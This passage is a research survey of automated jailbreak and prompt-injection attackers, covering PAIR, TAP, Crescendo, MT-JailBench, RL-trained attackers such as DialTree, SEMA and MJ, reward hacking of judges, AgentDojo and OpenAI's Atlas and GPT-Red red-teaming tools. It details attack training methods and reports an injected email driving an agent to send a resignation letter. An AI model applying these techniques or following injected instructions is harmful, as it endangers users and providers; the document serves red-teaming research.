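Instead of searching a tree, an attacker can restart the conversation from the beginning for each try. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 10% chance per try becomes about 65% after ten. The 116 calls in the smaller tree are enough for 23 separate five-turn conversations. If each had a 10% chance of success, at least one would work 91% of the time, and a tree search could add little. If only one conversation in 1,024 worked, 23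 tries would succeed about 2% of the time, and a good method for choosing branches in the tree would help a great deal.

The formula can overestimate success when p is an average over different goals. If attacks succeed on 20% of tries for half of the goals and never succeed for the other half, the average is 10%. Ten tries at each goal would achieve only about 45% of the goals, not the 65% the formula gives.

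### PAIR, TAP and Crescendo as searches

PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, searches for a successful prompt by repeated revision, without branching. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and the attacker model revises the prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, says the method can be interpreted as a search over candidate prompts and leaves multi-turn conversations to future work. PAIR usually needed only a few queries to jailbreak models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it had little success against Llama-2 and the first two versions of Claude.

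PAIR makes several attempts, but they aren't turns in a conversation because the target never sees the history of the attack, as *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) points out. When that study compared PAIR with multi-turn methods, it allowed PAIR five attempts and the others five turns, so that each made roughly the same number of calls to the target.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) adds branches to PAIR. In each round, the attacker model writes several revisions of every prompt it has kept. The program discards any that have drifted off topic, sends the rest to the target, and keeps the prompts whose replies score highest. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search. *Tree of Attacks* (2023), which introduced TAP, defines it by the number of revisions per prompt, the number of prompts kept and the number of rounds. With one revision per prompt and nothing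 discarded, TAP becomes PAIR. In the developers' tests, branching raised the success rate and pruning reduced the number of queries. The tree's depth is the number of times TAP has revised a prompt, and the target still receives each prompt as a single message with no conversation before it.

Crescendo searches through real conversations. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) have the attacker escalate by referring back to the target's own replies, and they also built a tool that automates the attack. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used another automated version, which allowed up to ten turns and ten backtracks (returns to an earlier point to try something else). This version follows one path at a time and backtracks when it gets stuck, while TAP develops several candidates side by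 side.

That study ran Crescendo against a model trained with circuit breakers, a defence that acts on the model's internal representations. An automated scorer counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful, while earlier research had found an average success rate of 3.8% for a range of single-turn attacks. The two figures come from different studies, so the budgets and judges may also differ. The researchers also found that automated scores did not always match their definition of success.

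### Does planning matter, or only the number of tries?

The experiments on this question measure jailbreaks, and the results could differ for injection. A successful injection often has a definite result, such as a revealed code word or an email sent to the attacker's address, so the choice of judge may matter less. Any advantage an attacker gains by reacting to the target's replies may also disappear when it can't see them.

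Some of the best evidence that an attacker's success depends mainly on the number of attempts comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker model up to ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests about hacking, and repeated the experiment 20 times per request. A monitor checked each prompt before the target answered. After each attempt, the attacker was told whether it had got past the monitor and whether the target's answer was harmful. The researchers compared the attacker's success rate with the rate expected from repeating its first attempt independently. They calculated the expected rate separately for each request as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the first attempt's success rate and n is the number of attempts. The expected rate was higher than the attacker's actual rate for every number of attempts above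 one.

If anything, the calculation favored the adaptive attacker, because a request that succeeds once in 50 tries will usually show no successes in 20, and the formula then treats it as impossible. Kramár and colleagues also improved the attacker's instructions, which raised first-attempt success from 20% to 26%, but independent repeats still did better. When they showed the attacker model successes and failures from other runs, it beat independent repeats only negligibly. But each attempt was a rewritten version of one request, so the experiment mainly tests whether the attacker model learned from its failures, not whether a gradual conversation helps.

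Extra attempts help more against some targets than others. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) counts a goal as reached if any of the first B attempts works. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, doubling B from 10 to 20 made little difference. Against the larger gpt-oss-120B, the success rate started much lower and levelled off only near 100 attempts. A limit on attempts would therefore protect gpt-oss-120B much more than the other two.

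Novikova and colleagues have evidence that the number of tries isn't everything. They compared four versions of R³, each limited to 20 calls to the target per run, and counted a task as a success if any of five runs worked:

| Version of R³ | Success within five runs |
|---|---:|
| Deletes failed turns and summarizes why they failed | 51.1% |
| Deletes failed turns and passes on the judge's explanation, without a summary | 48.3% |
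| Deletes failed turns and keeps no memory of them | 36.1% |
| Never deletes a turn | 35.6% |

Deleting failed turns did not help unless the attacker remembered them. The first two versions score too close together to show which is better, because half of each average comes from a benchmark with apparently only 15 tasks, where one extra success moves the average by about 3 points. The gap of about 15 points between remembering and forgetting is harder to attribute to chance.

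This could be consistent with the DeepMind result. An attacker model with no record of a failed message may write nearly the same message again, and its retries would then be less effective than independent ones. Memory could help R³ mainly by preventing such repetition. The most direct test would be to compare R³ with many independent single-message attempts on the same budget, which Novikova and colleagues have not yet done. They also used the same judge to steer the attack and to count successes, and their targets, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old.

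The conversation may also matter more for finding an attack than for delivering it. *M2S* reports that condensing multi-turn jailbreaks into one message made many models more vulnerable. *MultiBreak* found that attacks succeeded more often with more turns, but longer conversations also use more calls to the target.

### MT-JailBench: the same attacks under the same conditions

Published attacks differ in so many ways that their success rates are hard to compare. *MT-JailBench* deals with this by dividing each attack into five components:

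- The evaluation function is the judge.
- The attack strategy is the general approach, such as posing as a birdwatcher to get the code word.
- Prompt generation turns the strategy into messages.
- Prompt refinement rewrites a message that failed.
- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

In the decision process, generation and refinement choose the actions, the evaluation function gives the reward, and flow control determines which part of the tree to explore next.

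The researchers ran five published methods on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Crescendo and XTeaming write messages in response to the target's replies, and XTeaming also plans several strategies in advance. Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) plan a series of messages beforehand, although they may revise one that fails. The abundant budget allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target per request and let methods try multiple strategies or message sequences if designed to. The limited budget allowed ten exchanges and no restarts. Conversations had at most five turns under both budgets.

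The researchers also compared each method's own judge with a stricter rule, under which three judges all had to count the attack as a success. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Method | Abundant budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Abundant budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
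| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo looks like the weakest method in the first column but is second to XTeaming in the last. Against the other three targets (GPT-4o and two Llama-3 models), it came first under the strictest conditions.

Much of Chain of Attack's apparent strength came from the amount of searching it could do, since its success rate fell 35 points when its budget shrank. Crescendo's rate hardly changed, though against GPT-4o it rose from 74.2% to 79.3% on the smaller budget. Fewer tries are unlikely to have helped, so this rise is probably chance, and other differences of a few points may be too. The smaller budget reduced the number of strategies, retries and exchanges all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which restriction caused Chain of Attack's drop.

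FITD's high rate depended mostly on its judge. The rate fell by less than 6 points with the smaller budget, but by 59 when all three judges had to agree. In a separate test, Chain of Attack's judge accepted less than half as many FITD attacks as FITD's own judge did, even though the two judges were about equally lenient towards most other methods. The researchers suggest that a judge built for one attack may overfit to it. Requiring all three judges to agree is a stricter standard, but each judge is GPT-4o with different instructions, so they could all make the same mistake.

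To see which components mattered, the researchers started with Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with its equivalent from another method. They tested each combination on GPT-4o with up to 20 exchanges. Replacing Crescendo's prompt generation lowered the success rate substantially, while replacing its refinement or flow control had more moderate effects. The best generators came from Crescendo and XTeaming, the two methods that write messages in response to replies. This is some evidence that reacting to replies works better than following a fixed plan, but the generators also differ in other ways. The researchers also had to simplify several components to make them interchangeable. For example, they replaced Chain of Attack's backtracking with simple retries, so the test may undervalue it.

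They then combined Crescendo's prompt generation with XTeaming's refinement and flow control. The hybrid, CrescendoX, succeeded more often than either original method on 19 of 21 models. On GPT-5, it succeeded 38.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for XTeaming. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where Crescendo did better. XTeaming's flow control moves on only when a score beats the best so far, much like the rule that made R³ stall at high scores. The hybrid's results suggest that even such a crude filter can be useful.

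CrescendoX also worked against models defended by a guardrail that follows the whole conversation. It succeeded 84.1% of the time against Llama-3-70B and 81.1% against GPT-4o, compared with 88.7% and 84.3% in tests without defenses.

The last experiment compared two ways of varying the conversations between runs. XTeaming's generator used a different strategy from a prepared list on each run, while Crescendo's kept one strategy and relied on the attacker model's randomness. Both used the same refinement and flow control, and both had up to 15 runs per request, stopping once one succeeded. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs. XTeaming's improved more slowly but ended at about the same level.

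So the prepared list of strategies gave no clear advantage over repeated sampling from one good strategy. This doesn't show that planning is useless, because each Crescendo run also adapted to the target's replies. The results may be similar partly because the listed strategies led to similar conversations. The researchers measured how alike the messages were across runs, with higher scores meaning more alike. Against Llama-3-70B, XTeaming's opening messages were a little more varied than Crescendo's (0.756 against 0.784), but both methods averaged 0.784 over all turns.

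## How does reinforcement learning train an attacker in simulated conversations?

Programs such as TAP and Crescendo start a new search for every goal. Reinforcement learning does much of the searching beforehand, in simulated conversations, so that the trained attacker needs fewer tries on new goals.

Four recent programs, DialTree, SEMA, SEMA-Auto and MJ, use reinforcement learning to train attackers in simulated conversations. All four are jailbreak programs, so their results may not hold for prompt injection. They train only the attacker, with a fixed target and no detector.

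All four programs use versions of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for training models on mathematics. Unlike a maths problem, which has one answer that software can check, a conversation has many turns and an unreliable judge. Each program is largely an attempt to address a problem that this difference causes.

### One training step

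A step starts with a single goal, such as getting the code word. The attacker model has several separate conversations about it, which together form a group, and a judge gives each conversation a reward. The algorithm then calculates each conversation's advantage, which is its distance from the group average in standard deviations. For conversation i with reward Rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

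Suppose the attacker has four conversations and gets the code word only in the first. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ÷ 4), or about 0.433.

| Conversation | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Second | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

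This uses the population standard deviation, as Park and colleagues do. The sample version would give +1.5 and −0.5.

Next, the algorithm updates the policy by making every token (a word or part of a word) that the attacker wrote in the first conversation somewhat more probable, and every token from the other three somewhat less probable. The size of the change depends on the advantage. Two limits keep the model from changing too much at once. One removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has changed by a certain proportion. The other is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning. The updated attacker then has new conversations, and the cycle repeats.

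Older algorithms train a second model to predict how well a conversation will go, then compare the actual result with that prediction. GRPO compares the result with the group average instead, so it doesn't need a second model.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If one of eight conversations succeeds, that success has an advantage of +2.65. If three of four conversations succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.58 and the failure has −1.73.

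The division also removes the scale of the rewards. If a judge gives graded scores of 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. A difference of 0.01, which may be just noise in the judge's scores, then changes the attacker as much as a real success would.

If all four conversations fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The attacker then learns nothing from the group about how to reach the goal.

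### When almost every conversation fails

Groups in which every conversation scores zero are common early in training, a problem known as sparse reward. If an attacker succeeds in 1% of its conversations, 96% of groups of four and 74% of groups of thirty will contain only failures.

Some attacker models refuse to write attacks because they have had safety training too. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *SEMA* that Llama-3.2-3B kept refusing and learned nothing until they fine-tuned it on attack plans it had written itself. The other programs can start with a similar stage, though Park and colleagues treat it as optional. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned DialTree's attacker on several hundred conversations they had curated, so their claim that DialTree needs no manually curated data can apply only to the reinforcement learning that follows.

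DialTree deals with sparse reward by replacing GRPO's separate conversations with the tree of conversations described earlier. Branches share everything up to the point where they split, so training compares different messages in the same situation. Each surviving path in the finished tree counts as one conversation, so an opening message that leads to several successes gets credit from all of them.

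The program also prunes the tree on every turn, discarding branches where the attacker's output is malformed or a classifier labels the conversation off-topic. If too many branches remain, it drops some at random.

Guo and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested the resulting attackers on three targets. The success rate fell by 9.8 percentage points on average without branching, and by 25 points without the format and topic checks. So removing bad conversations from the training data helped more than branching did, at least in this smaller version of the experiment.

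### The forgotten format

DialTree's attacker has to label its output so that the program can separate its private reasoning from the message for the target. After fine-tuning, it almost always did this correctly, but during reinforcement learning, more than 70% of its outputs came to lack either the reasoning or the message.

Guo and colleagues think GRPO itself caused this. About 60% of the early conversations had negative advantages, and the algorithm makes every token in such a conversation less probable, including the labels, which the attacker had written correctly and which had nothing to do with the failure.

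Their remedy is to leave the labels out of the update only when a conversation has a negative advantage. With this rule, fewer than half of the conversations were malformed for most of training, and the reward rose steadily. With no protection, nearly all conversations were malformed within 40 steps, and the reward fell almost to zero.

They also tried leaving the labels out of every update, but this only delayed the collapse until about step 60. Training on the messages alone can still change how a language model writes the labels, because it uses the same parameters for all its tokens. The labels apparently needed regular reinforcement from the better conversations.

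After training only against Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, DialTree's attacker succeeded 81.5% of the time on average over 12 targets. XTeaming, the next-best method tested, averaged about 37%. DialTree's success rates ranged from 53.5% against GPT-oss-20B to 90% against GPT-4.1-mini, and it reached 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet. These are older models, and newer ones may resist better.

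DialTree got these results without using its tree during testing. For each of 200 HarmBench goals, the attacker had one conversation of up to five turns, and it succeeded only if GPT-4o gave a reply the highest score on a five-point harmfulness scale. Counting only these queries makes the method look very efficient, because it leaves out all the conversations in training. Someone training an attacker can run those against a small model on their own computer, where no provider can see them.

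The extra turns seem to have helped. The share of conversations with a top-scoring reply rose from 26.1% on the first turn to 60% on the fourth. But about a quarter of the conversations had already succeeded with one message.

### Keeping to the goal

In a long conversation, the attacker's messages can stray from its goal, which Feng and colleagues call intent drift. For example, if the assistant answers a question about the code word with a remark about birdwatching, the attacker might ask about binoculars. The assistant then recommends a pair, and the conversation continues without a refusal or any progress toward the code word.

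The SEMA program prevents the target's replies from causing drift by having the attacker write all its messages before the target answers any. This also makes the search smaller, since there are far fewer fixed plans than reactive ones.

An attacker can also drift while writing a plan, so SEMA's reward includes a measure of whether the target's final reply still concerns the original goal:

R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

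An evaluator model scores each reply from 0 to 1 on alignment (how well it matches the goal), risk (how harmful it is) and detail (how specific it is). The reward is the alignment score multiplied by the average of the other two, so even a harmful and detailed reply gets no reward if its alignment is 0. A reply that scores 0.8 for risk and 0.6 for detail gets a reward of 0.7 if its alignment is 1, but only 0.14 if its alignment is 0.2.

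When Feng and colleagues trained an attacker without the alignment score, its average success rate across three targets fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the targets refused less often. The attacker had started to drift towards requests that the targets were more likely to answer.

On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the main version of SEMA succeeded 80.1% of the time on average against Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. The attacker had trained on 80% of those requests. On HarmBench, which it had not trained on, it averaged 75.0%, so most of the skill carried over to new goals.

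Longer plans helped only up to a point. SEMA did best with a limit of seven turns and worse with ten, and Feng and colleagues guess that their small attacker model couldn't write good ten-turn plans. DialTree did slightly worse with seven turns than with five. Guo and colleagues guess that this is because the reward comes only at the end and becomes harder to learn from as conversations grow.

### Learning when to stop

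An attacker with a fixed plan continues even if the target has already complied. Many reactive attackers avoid this by consulting a judge after every reply, which adds computation. The attacker in *SEMA-Auto*, by some of the same researchers as SEMA, decides for itself whether to continue.

Under ordinary GRPO, the attacker's decision to continue or stop collapsed within the first one or two updates and never recovered. The attacker either continued every time until it ran out of turns or stopped every time after one message. Runs with identical settings but different random seeds ended at opposite extremes.

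Before training, the attacker wrongly stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals and wrongly continued after 56.9% of replies that met the request but included a disclaimer. A model that can't distinguish refusals from successes can't learn to treat them differently, because an update that makes it more likely to stop after a success also makes it more likely to stop after a refusal.

A bonus for stopping at the right time doesn't solve this. Once the attacker always continues, every conversation in the group gets the same bonus, zero, so the bonus has no effect after GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The attacker would have to stop at least once by chance before GRPO could reinforce stopping.

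Even when some conversations do stop, the advantage is the wrong measure because it depends on how the whole conversation compares with the others in the group, while the right decision depends only on the latest reply. The decision still collapsed when the researchers blocked all direct updates to it, much as DialTree's labels did when Guo and colleagues left them out of every update.

The solution was to train the decision to stop or continue on correct answers instead of GRPO's comparisons. An evaluator model scores each reply during training. If the score is high enough, the correct decision is to stop, and otherwise it is to continue. The attacker learns these answers by supervised training, while GRPO continues to improve its messages. The tests had equal numbers of both decisions, so an attacker that always made the same one would be right 50% of the time. Plain GRPO produced an attacker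 that was right 59.7% of the time, and the strongest version of the new training raised this to 92.1%.

The trained attacker succeeded on 76.0% of AdvBench goals against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 3.0 turns on average. SEMA's fixed seven-turn plans succeeded on 54.8%, and XTeaming, the best reactive method in the comparison, succeeded on 43.8%. Like SEMA, the attacker had trained on most of these goals. Its success rate on HarmBench was 66.7%, with 3.7 turns on average.

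SEMA and SEMA-Auto were both trained against Llama-3.1-8B. Against that model, SEMA scored slightly higher than SEMA-Auto on AdvBench (79.0% versus 77.5%). SEMA-Auto's advantage appeared mainly against other models, which suggests that reacting to replies helps most when the attacker hasn't trained against its target.

Rehearsing against Llama wasn't enough for the most resistant models. The researchers therefore trained a separate attacker against each of four such models, and did the same for SEMA and for TRACE, the method from *Not All Turns Matter*. These are the success rates on HarmBench, with one conversation per goal:

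| Target | SEMA-Auto | SEMA | TRACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.5% | 61.6% | 54.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 54.1% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.5% | 40.9% | 39.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4% | 26.4% | 3.8% |
| Average | 59.6% | 45.8% | 31.2% |

Methods without training succeeded at most 6.3% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, so 38.4% is a large improvement. But training directly against a model didn't always work, as TRACE's result shows. It also requires many hostile conversations with that model. The developer could notice these conversations if it alone runs the model, but nobody could if the model is open-weight, like GPT-oss-120B.

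MJ shows the same dependence on the training target. After training against Llama-3.1-8B, one version reached only 11% to 20% against GPT-oss-20B on three benchmarks, even with three conversations per goal. After training against GPT-oss-20B, MJ's versions averaged between 88% and 96%. DialTree reached 53.5% against GPT-oss-20B after training on a far weaker model, so some attackers transfer much better than others.

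### Giving credit to single turns

Ordinary GRPO gives every message in a conversation the same advantage, whether or not the message helped. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which messages contributed to the reward.

Park and colleagues point out a particular error in giving the whole conversation one advantage: a message can get credit for rewards that came before it. Suppose a judge scores every reply in two short conversations:

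| | First reply | Second reply | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversation A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Conversation B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The totals have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so both messages in A get +1 and both in B get −1. The algorithm reinforces A's second message even though it got a worse reply than B's second message.

MJ calculates a separate advantage for each turn, counting only the rewards from that turn onwards. For the first turn, the comparison is still 0.9 against 0.6, so A's message gets +1. For the second, the comparison is 0.1 against 0.5, so A's message gets −1 and B's gets +1.

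This removes credit for the past, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. B's second message followed a different first message, which may have made it more effective. DialTree's branches give a fairer comparison because they share a history, although Guo and colleagues still assign one advantage to each complete path.

MJ counts later rewards because some messages only prepare for later ones. Park and colleagues tested this with a version that separates the reward for the current reply from the rewards for later replies. The average success rate against Llama-3.1-8B was 90.6% when they ignored the later rewards and 97.3% when they gave both parts equal weight.

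Assigning credit to individual turns helped less. Park and colleagues compared MJ with an otherwise matched attacker that gave every message the same credit, based on the final reply. With one conversation per goal, MJ's better version succeeded 87.8% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 84.1% for the simpler method. On three other targets, the rates were 88.7% and 84.2%. With three conversations per goal, the simpler method was about as good, and against Llama it did slightly better than one of MJ's two versions.

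Credit assignment probably doesn't explain most of MJ's lead over earlier attackers. In the main comparison, MJ averaged about 98% and SEMA 86.6%, but MJ used a newer and larger attacker model. An appendix gives results for MJ with SEMA's attacker model. Averaging those results gives 89.1% and 92.9% for MJ's two versions, which reduces the lead from more than 11 points to between about 3 and 6.

### Why the success rates aren't comparable

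It would be a mistake to rank the programs by their headline figures, because each figure answers a different question:

| Program | Goals | What counts as a success | Judge in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| DialTree | HarmBench, 200 goals | A harmful reply in one conversation | GPT-4o, top score only | 81.5%, 12 targets |
| SEMA | AdvBench, mostly training goals | The last reply in one conversation | A language-model classifier | 80.1%, 3 targets |
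| SEMA-Auto | HarmBench, 159 goals | The last reply in one conversation | HarmBench's classifier | 59.6%, 4 hardened targets |
| MJ | Three benchmarks | Any reply in up to three conversations | HarmBench's classifier | about 98%, 4 targets |

SEMA-Auto has the lowest figure here mainly because its targets were the hardest.

The definition of success alone can change a result by more than 25 percentage points. With the same judge, the same MJ attacker scored 97.8% against Llama-3.1-8B when any reply in three conversations could count, and 71.4% when only the last reply in one conversation did. The stricter rule also nearly eliminated MJ's lead over SEMA, which scored 71.1% on this target. On the other targets, MJ stayed ahead by about 13 points.

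XTeaming appears in all four papers, so it gives some idea of how much the test conditions matter. For the same method, the same target (Llama-3.1-8B) and goals from the same benchmark (HarmBench), the papers report four very different success rates:

| Paper | XTeaming's success rate |
|---|---:|
| Feng and colleagues | 22.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | 43.0% |
| *SEMA-Auto* | 50.3% |
| Park and colleagues | 77.0% |

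The lowest figure comes from a test in which XTeaming adapted its messages to GPT-4o's replies before sending them to Llama. The highest, which Park and colleagues took from an earlier paper, comes from a test that allowed three conversations per goal. Each paper's researchers ran or chose these comparisons to show that their own program was better, so they had more reason to tune it than its rivals. *MT-JailBench* tests attacks under the same conditions, but its main comparison includes none of these four programs.

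### How an attacker learns to exploit the judge

An attacker can learn to cause the judge to make mistakes instead of learning to attack, as in the earlier example of listing bird names. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Feng and colleagues rewarded an attacker whenever the target's reply contained no refusal. The attacker learned to ask harmless questions, which the target had no reason to refuse. Its success rate was perfect by that measure but zero according to a stricter judge.

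This reward wasn't a strange choice, because researchers have used the absence of a refusal as a measure of success. Feng and colleagues compared it with two other judges on the same AdvBench attacks against GPT-oss-20B:

| Method | No refusal | HarmBench's classifier | Language-model classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ActorAttack | 88.3% | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| SEMA | 62.7% | 57.7% | 36.0% |

ActorAttack looks much stronger than SEMA in the first column but much weaker in the last, because most of its conversations avoided a refusal by drifting away from the goal.

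A judge can also change what the attacker learns without making an obvious mistake. *SEMA-Auto* varied how high a reply had to score to count as a success. Attacks averaged 2.47 messages at the strictest threshold but only 1.02 at a more lenient one, where the multi-turn attacker had become a single-turn one. The final rewards were almost the same, so the reward alone wouldn't have revealed the difference.

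Repeated judging makes a false success more likely. Suppose an attacker checks with a judge after every turn and stops at the first reply the judge accepts, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed replies. Over ten failed replies, the judge will accept at least one about 40% of the time if its errors are independent. If the same judge also decides the final result, it may count many of these failures as successes.

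*SEMA-Auto* raises this concern about TRACE, which uses HarmBench's classifier during its attacks. Against Qwen2.5-3B, TRACE's success rate was 76.3% on AdvBench with a different judge and 94.3% on HarmBench with that classifier. SEMA-Auto's success rate also rose, from 87.1% to 95.6%, although it doesn't use a judge during an attack. So the change of benchmark and judge probably explains part of TRACE's increase, but perhaps not all of it.

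The usual precaution is to test with a judge that the attacker didn't train on. DialTree trained with a small safety classifier and tested with GPT-4o, while MJ trained with Qwen3Guard and tested with HarmBench's classifier. The second judge catches an attacker that exploits a weakness in the first, unless both share that weakness. Guo and colleagues therefore had three people rate 132 replies from 30 conversations. The raters' agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.747, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is good but imperfect, and 30 conversations are too few to rule out an exploit that works on only some kinds of goal.

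## How are attackers trained against agents that use tools?

An agent with tools can do harm without writing anything forbidden, for example by forwarding a private email to a stranger. Training an attacker against such an agent therefore requires a simulated workplace as well as a conversation, and a new definition of success that counts harmful actions.

### What changes when success is an action

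DialTree, SEMA, SEMA-Auto and MJ all needed a judge to decide whether a reply was harmful. An unauthorised action, by contrast, leaves evidence that software can check. If the attacker wants the agent to email the code word "heron" to an outside address, a few lines of code can search the outgoing mail for that word. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

An attacker can exploit flaws in the software that checks whether an attack succeeded. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. In one exercise, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and software checked the replies for them. An attacker asked for an answer in Chinese and earned the reward because the software counted the answer as a violation, though few people would call that a successful injection.

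Rewards are also rarer than in jailbreaking. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that a jailbreak pushes the target towards general compliance, which can increase by degrees, whereas an injection has to produce a particular tool call with the right details. If the agent sends the right file to the wrong address, the attacker gets no reward. Almost all randomly generated attacks fail, so GRPO has little to learn from.

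The attacker may also control very little of what the agent reads. Someone who plants an email, for example, controls only one message in a full inbox. During training, GPT-Red could change only a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files, and any attack that broke the rules got zero reward. Without such limits, an attacker can learn to win by editing things that no outsider could reach.

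### What a simulator has to contain

Suppose the assistant with the code word can read files and send email. A simulation needs working tools, a task from the user, such as summarising meeting notes, and a file containing text that the attacker controls. After each run, the simulation checks whether the outgoing mail contains the code word and whether the summary is correct.

The check on the summary matters because an agent that refuses to open any file is safe from injection but useless. It also matters to the attacker, since a user is more likely to notice an attack that stops the agent from doing its work.

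Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a simulator with all of these parts. It has four environments:

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Combinations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

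AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gives 629 test cases. A user task might be to count the day's appointments, and an injection task might be to send a security code to the attacker. Chen and colleagues used a later version with 949 test cases.

AgentDojo's environments are ordinary software that tracks the inbox, the calendar and so on. For each task, a short function checks the environment after the run to see whether the agent did what the user or the attacker wanted. An earlier benchmark, ToolEmu, used language models to simulate the tools and judge the results. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected this approach because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the simulator or the judge.

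They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's task.

An injection can fool an agent, but the agent may still fail to carry out the attacker's task. This may be why more capable models tended to be easier to attack in the 2024 tests. AgentDojo can therefore give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that this shows whether the agent can complete the task under the best conditions.

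### How OpenAI's Atlas attacker rehearses

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent can click and type on web pages for the user. In December 2025, OpenAI described an attacker that tests its injections against this agent before using them. While reasoning about an attack, the attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.

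A record of what the agent did is much more useful to the attacker than a verdict of success or failure. An attack fails if the agent reads the injection and dismisses it, or if the agent never opens the page, but the attacker should respond differently in each case.

OpenAI's own attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't. This helps the company find weaknesses first, but an attack found this way might have been much harder for an outsider to find.

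In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants one email in a user's inbox and does nothing more. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email, follows its instructions, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI says its attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks that take the agent tens or even hundreds of steps.

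OpenAI uses the attacker in a loop. When the attacker discovers a new kind of attack, the company trains an updated agent to resist it, prioritizing attacks that currently work. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions, and other safeguards. The loop can also include techniques that OpenAI sees real attackers using. By the time of the announcement, all Atlas users had an agent that OpenAI had retrained this way. The retraining changes the agent, though better monitoring could include a separate detector.

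OpenAI published no success rates for the Atlas attacker, and its announcement doesn't say how many rehearsals the injections needed or how much the retrained agent improved. Outsiders therefore can't compare this attacker with others or judge how much the loop has helped.

### What rehearsal adds

OpenAI published figures for GPT-Red in July 2026. Like the Atlas attacker, GPT-Red tests its draft attacks on the target before finalizing them. OpenAI trained it alongside varied defender models that were learning to resist it.

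OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Each scenario opens with a prepared conversation of several turns and has one slot for the attacker's text. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

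Training explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it had to write its attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red, which could also test drafts, did better still.

Wallace and colleagues also tested rehearsal separately, using direct prompt injection and an attacker model with no further training. For the same number of queries to the target, repeatedly revising one attack worked better than making independent attempts, especially when there were many queries. Kramár and colleagues found the opposite with jailbreaks, perhaps because their attacker got less feedback than OpenAI's tool can return, which includes everything the target did and comments from judges.

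### RL-Hammer: learning from an easier target

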